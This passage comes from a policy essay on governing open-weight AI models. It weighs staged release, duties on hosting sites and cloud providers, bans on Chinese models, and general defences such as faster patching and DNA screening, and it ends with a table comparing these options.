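In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety testing, which included deliberately training the model to be malicious. It decided the model was no more dangerous than others already available, and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models without presenting comparable tests, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel. The paper calls for shared standards for when a release is safe, with stricter conditions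 for more capable models.

They also suggest that developers might someday give the most dangerous weights only to verified users for approved purposes. That would preserve many of the benefits for researchers, but a single approved user could end the restriction by leaking the weights. A leak becomes more likely as a developer approves more people.

### Hosting sites, cloud companies and bans

Most people get open-weight models from hosting sites such as Hugging Face or the Chinese site ModelScope. Governments could require these sites to check who downloads the most dangerous models and to remove versions without safeguards. Petropoulos and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of these "uncensored" models, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss.

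A rule like this wouldn't change the release date. It would mainly delay careless attackers, since skilled ones can remove the safeguards themselves or use a site in another country. Tse and colleagues also note that a model's usage restrictions often disappear when people upload modified copies. The sites would have to check an enormous number of these copies, and would sometimes take down models that safety researchers had modified for good reasons.

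Cloud companies may be better placed, because few people own enough hardware to run the largest models. A government could require them to verify customers who rent that much computing, keep records and report signs of an attack. This could help investigators trace an attack afterwards and might stop some attacks in progress. But close monitoring would take away the privacy that draws many businesses to open-weight models, and attackers could use stolen accounts or their own machines. The Biden administration proposed making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, but the rule never took effect.

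Banning Americans from using Chinese open-weight models would do less for the warning window. Attackers could still download the weights just as early, and a rule against using Kimi won't deter a criminal who is willing to break into a hospital. A ban might serve other aims by protecting American companies from hidden flaws in Chinese models and depriving the developers of some income.

A ban would also be very disruptive. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for about 40% of new modified models on Hugging Face. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises the question of how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved,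 or one that a company ran on its own servers. The article favors punishing misuse of models instead.

Any American rule requiring a licence to publish weights could also face a court challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends free-speech protections in any licensing system. That uncertainty is a reason to keep such a system narrow.

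### Defences that need no warning

Governments can also prepare without knowing which model is coming. Semafor calls enforcing a ban on open models "futile" and recommends preparing for a world in which anyone can use powerful models without safeguards.

Faster patching is the clearest example. In the time budget, defenders needed three months to install a fix and finished a month too late. If they could install it in one month, they would finish a month early with the same warning, and four months late instead of six with no warning. Governments could pay for spare equipment so that a water plant can update its controls without shutting down, or require manufacturers to make updates automatic. These measures would also help against human hackers, so the money wouldn't be wasted if the feared model never appeared.

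DNA screening works similarly, because a supplier that checks every order and customer doesn't need to know whether an AI model helped with the design. To close the gaps, governments would have to require screening from every supplier, and preferably from the makers of machines that let laboratories print DNA themselves. Other countries would have to do the same, because an attacker can order from abroad.

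Petropoulos and colleagues want the agencies that protect infrastructure and guard against weapons to work with AI testing institutes, and they give the example of the international chemical weapons watchdog, which already has a scientific board that reviews how new technology affects its work. Experts on power grids could tell the institutes which attacks to test for, and the institutes could tell those experts what new models can do.

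The main difficulty with general preparation is that thousands of organisations have to do it, and many have ignored the same advice for years. A specific warning can persuade a hospital's managers to spend money on a problem they would otherwise put off. General preparation also can't cover some dangers, such as a virus that nobody has designed yet. But it is the only option here that would help if a dangerous open-weight model appeared tomorrow.

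| Option | Lengthens the warning window? | Shortens the time defence needs? | Only detects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests of published models | No | Only the assessment | Mostly |
| Controls on chips and cloud computing | Yes, perhaps by months | No | No |
| Action against distillation | Probably, by an unknown amount | No | No |
| China's draft export rules | Possibly, for the largest models | No | No |
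| Filtering training data | Yes, probably more for biology than for hacking | No | No |
| Staged release | Yes, by about two weeks so far | No, but some defenders can start early | No |
| Duties on hosting sites | Slightly, for careless attackers | No | No |
| Duties on cloud companies | Slightly, for attackers who rent computing | No | Partly |
| Bans on use | No | No, and they could slow some defenders | No |
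| Faster patching and DNA screening | No | Yes | No |
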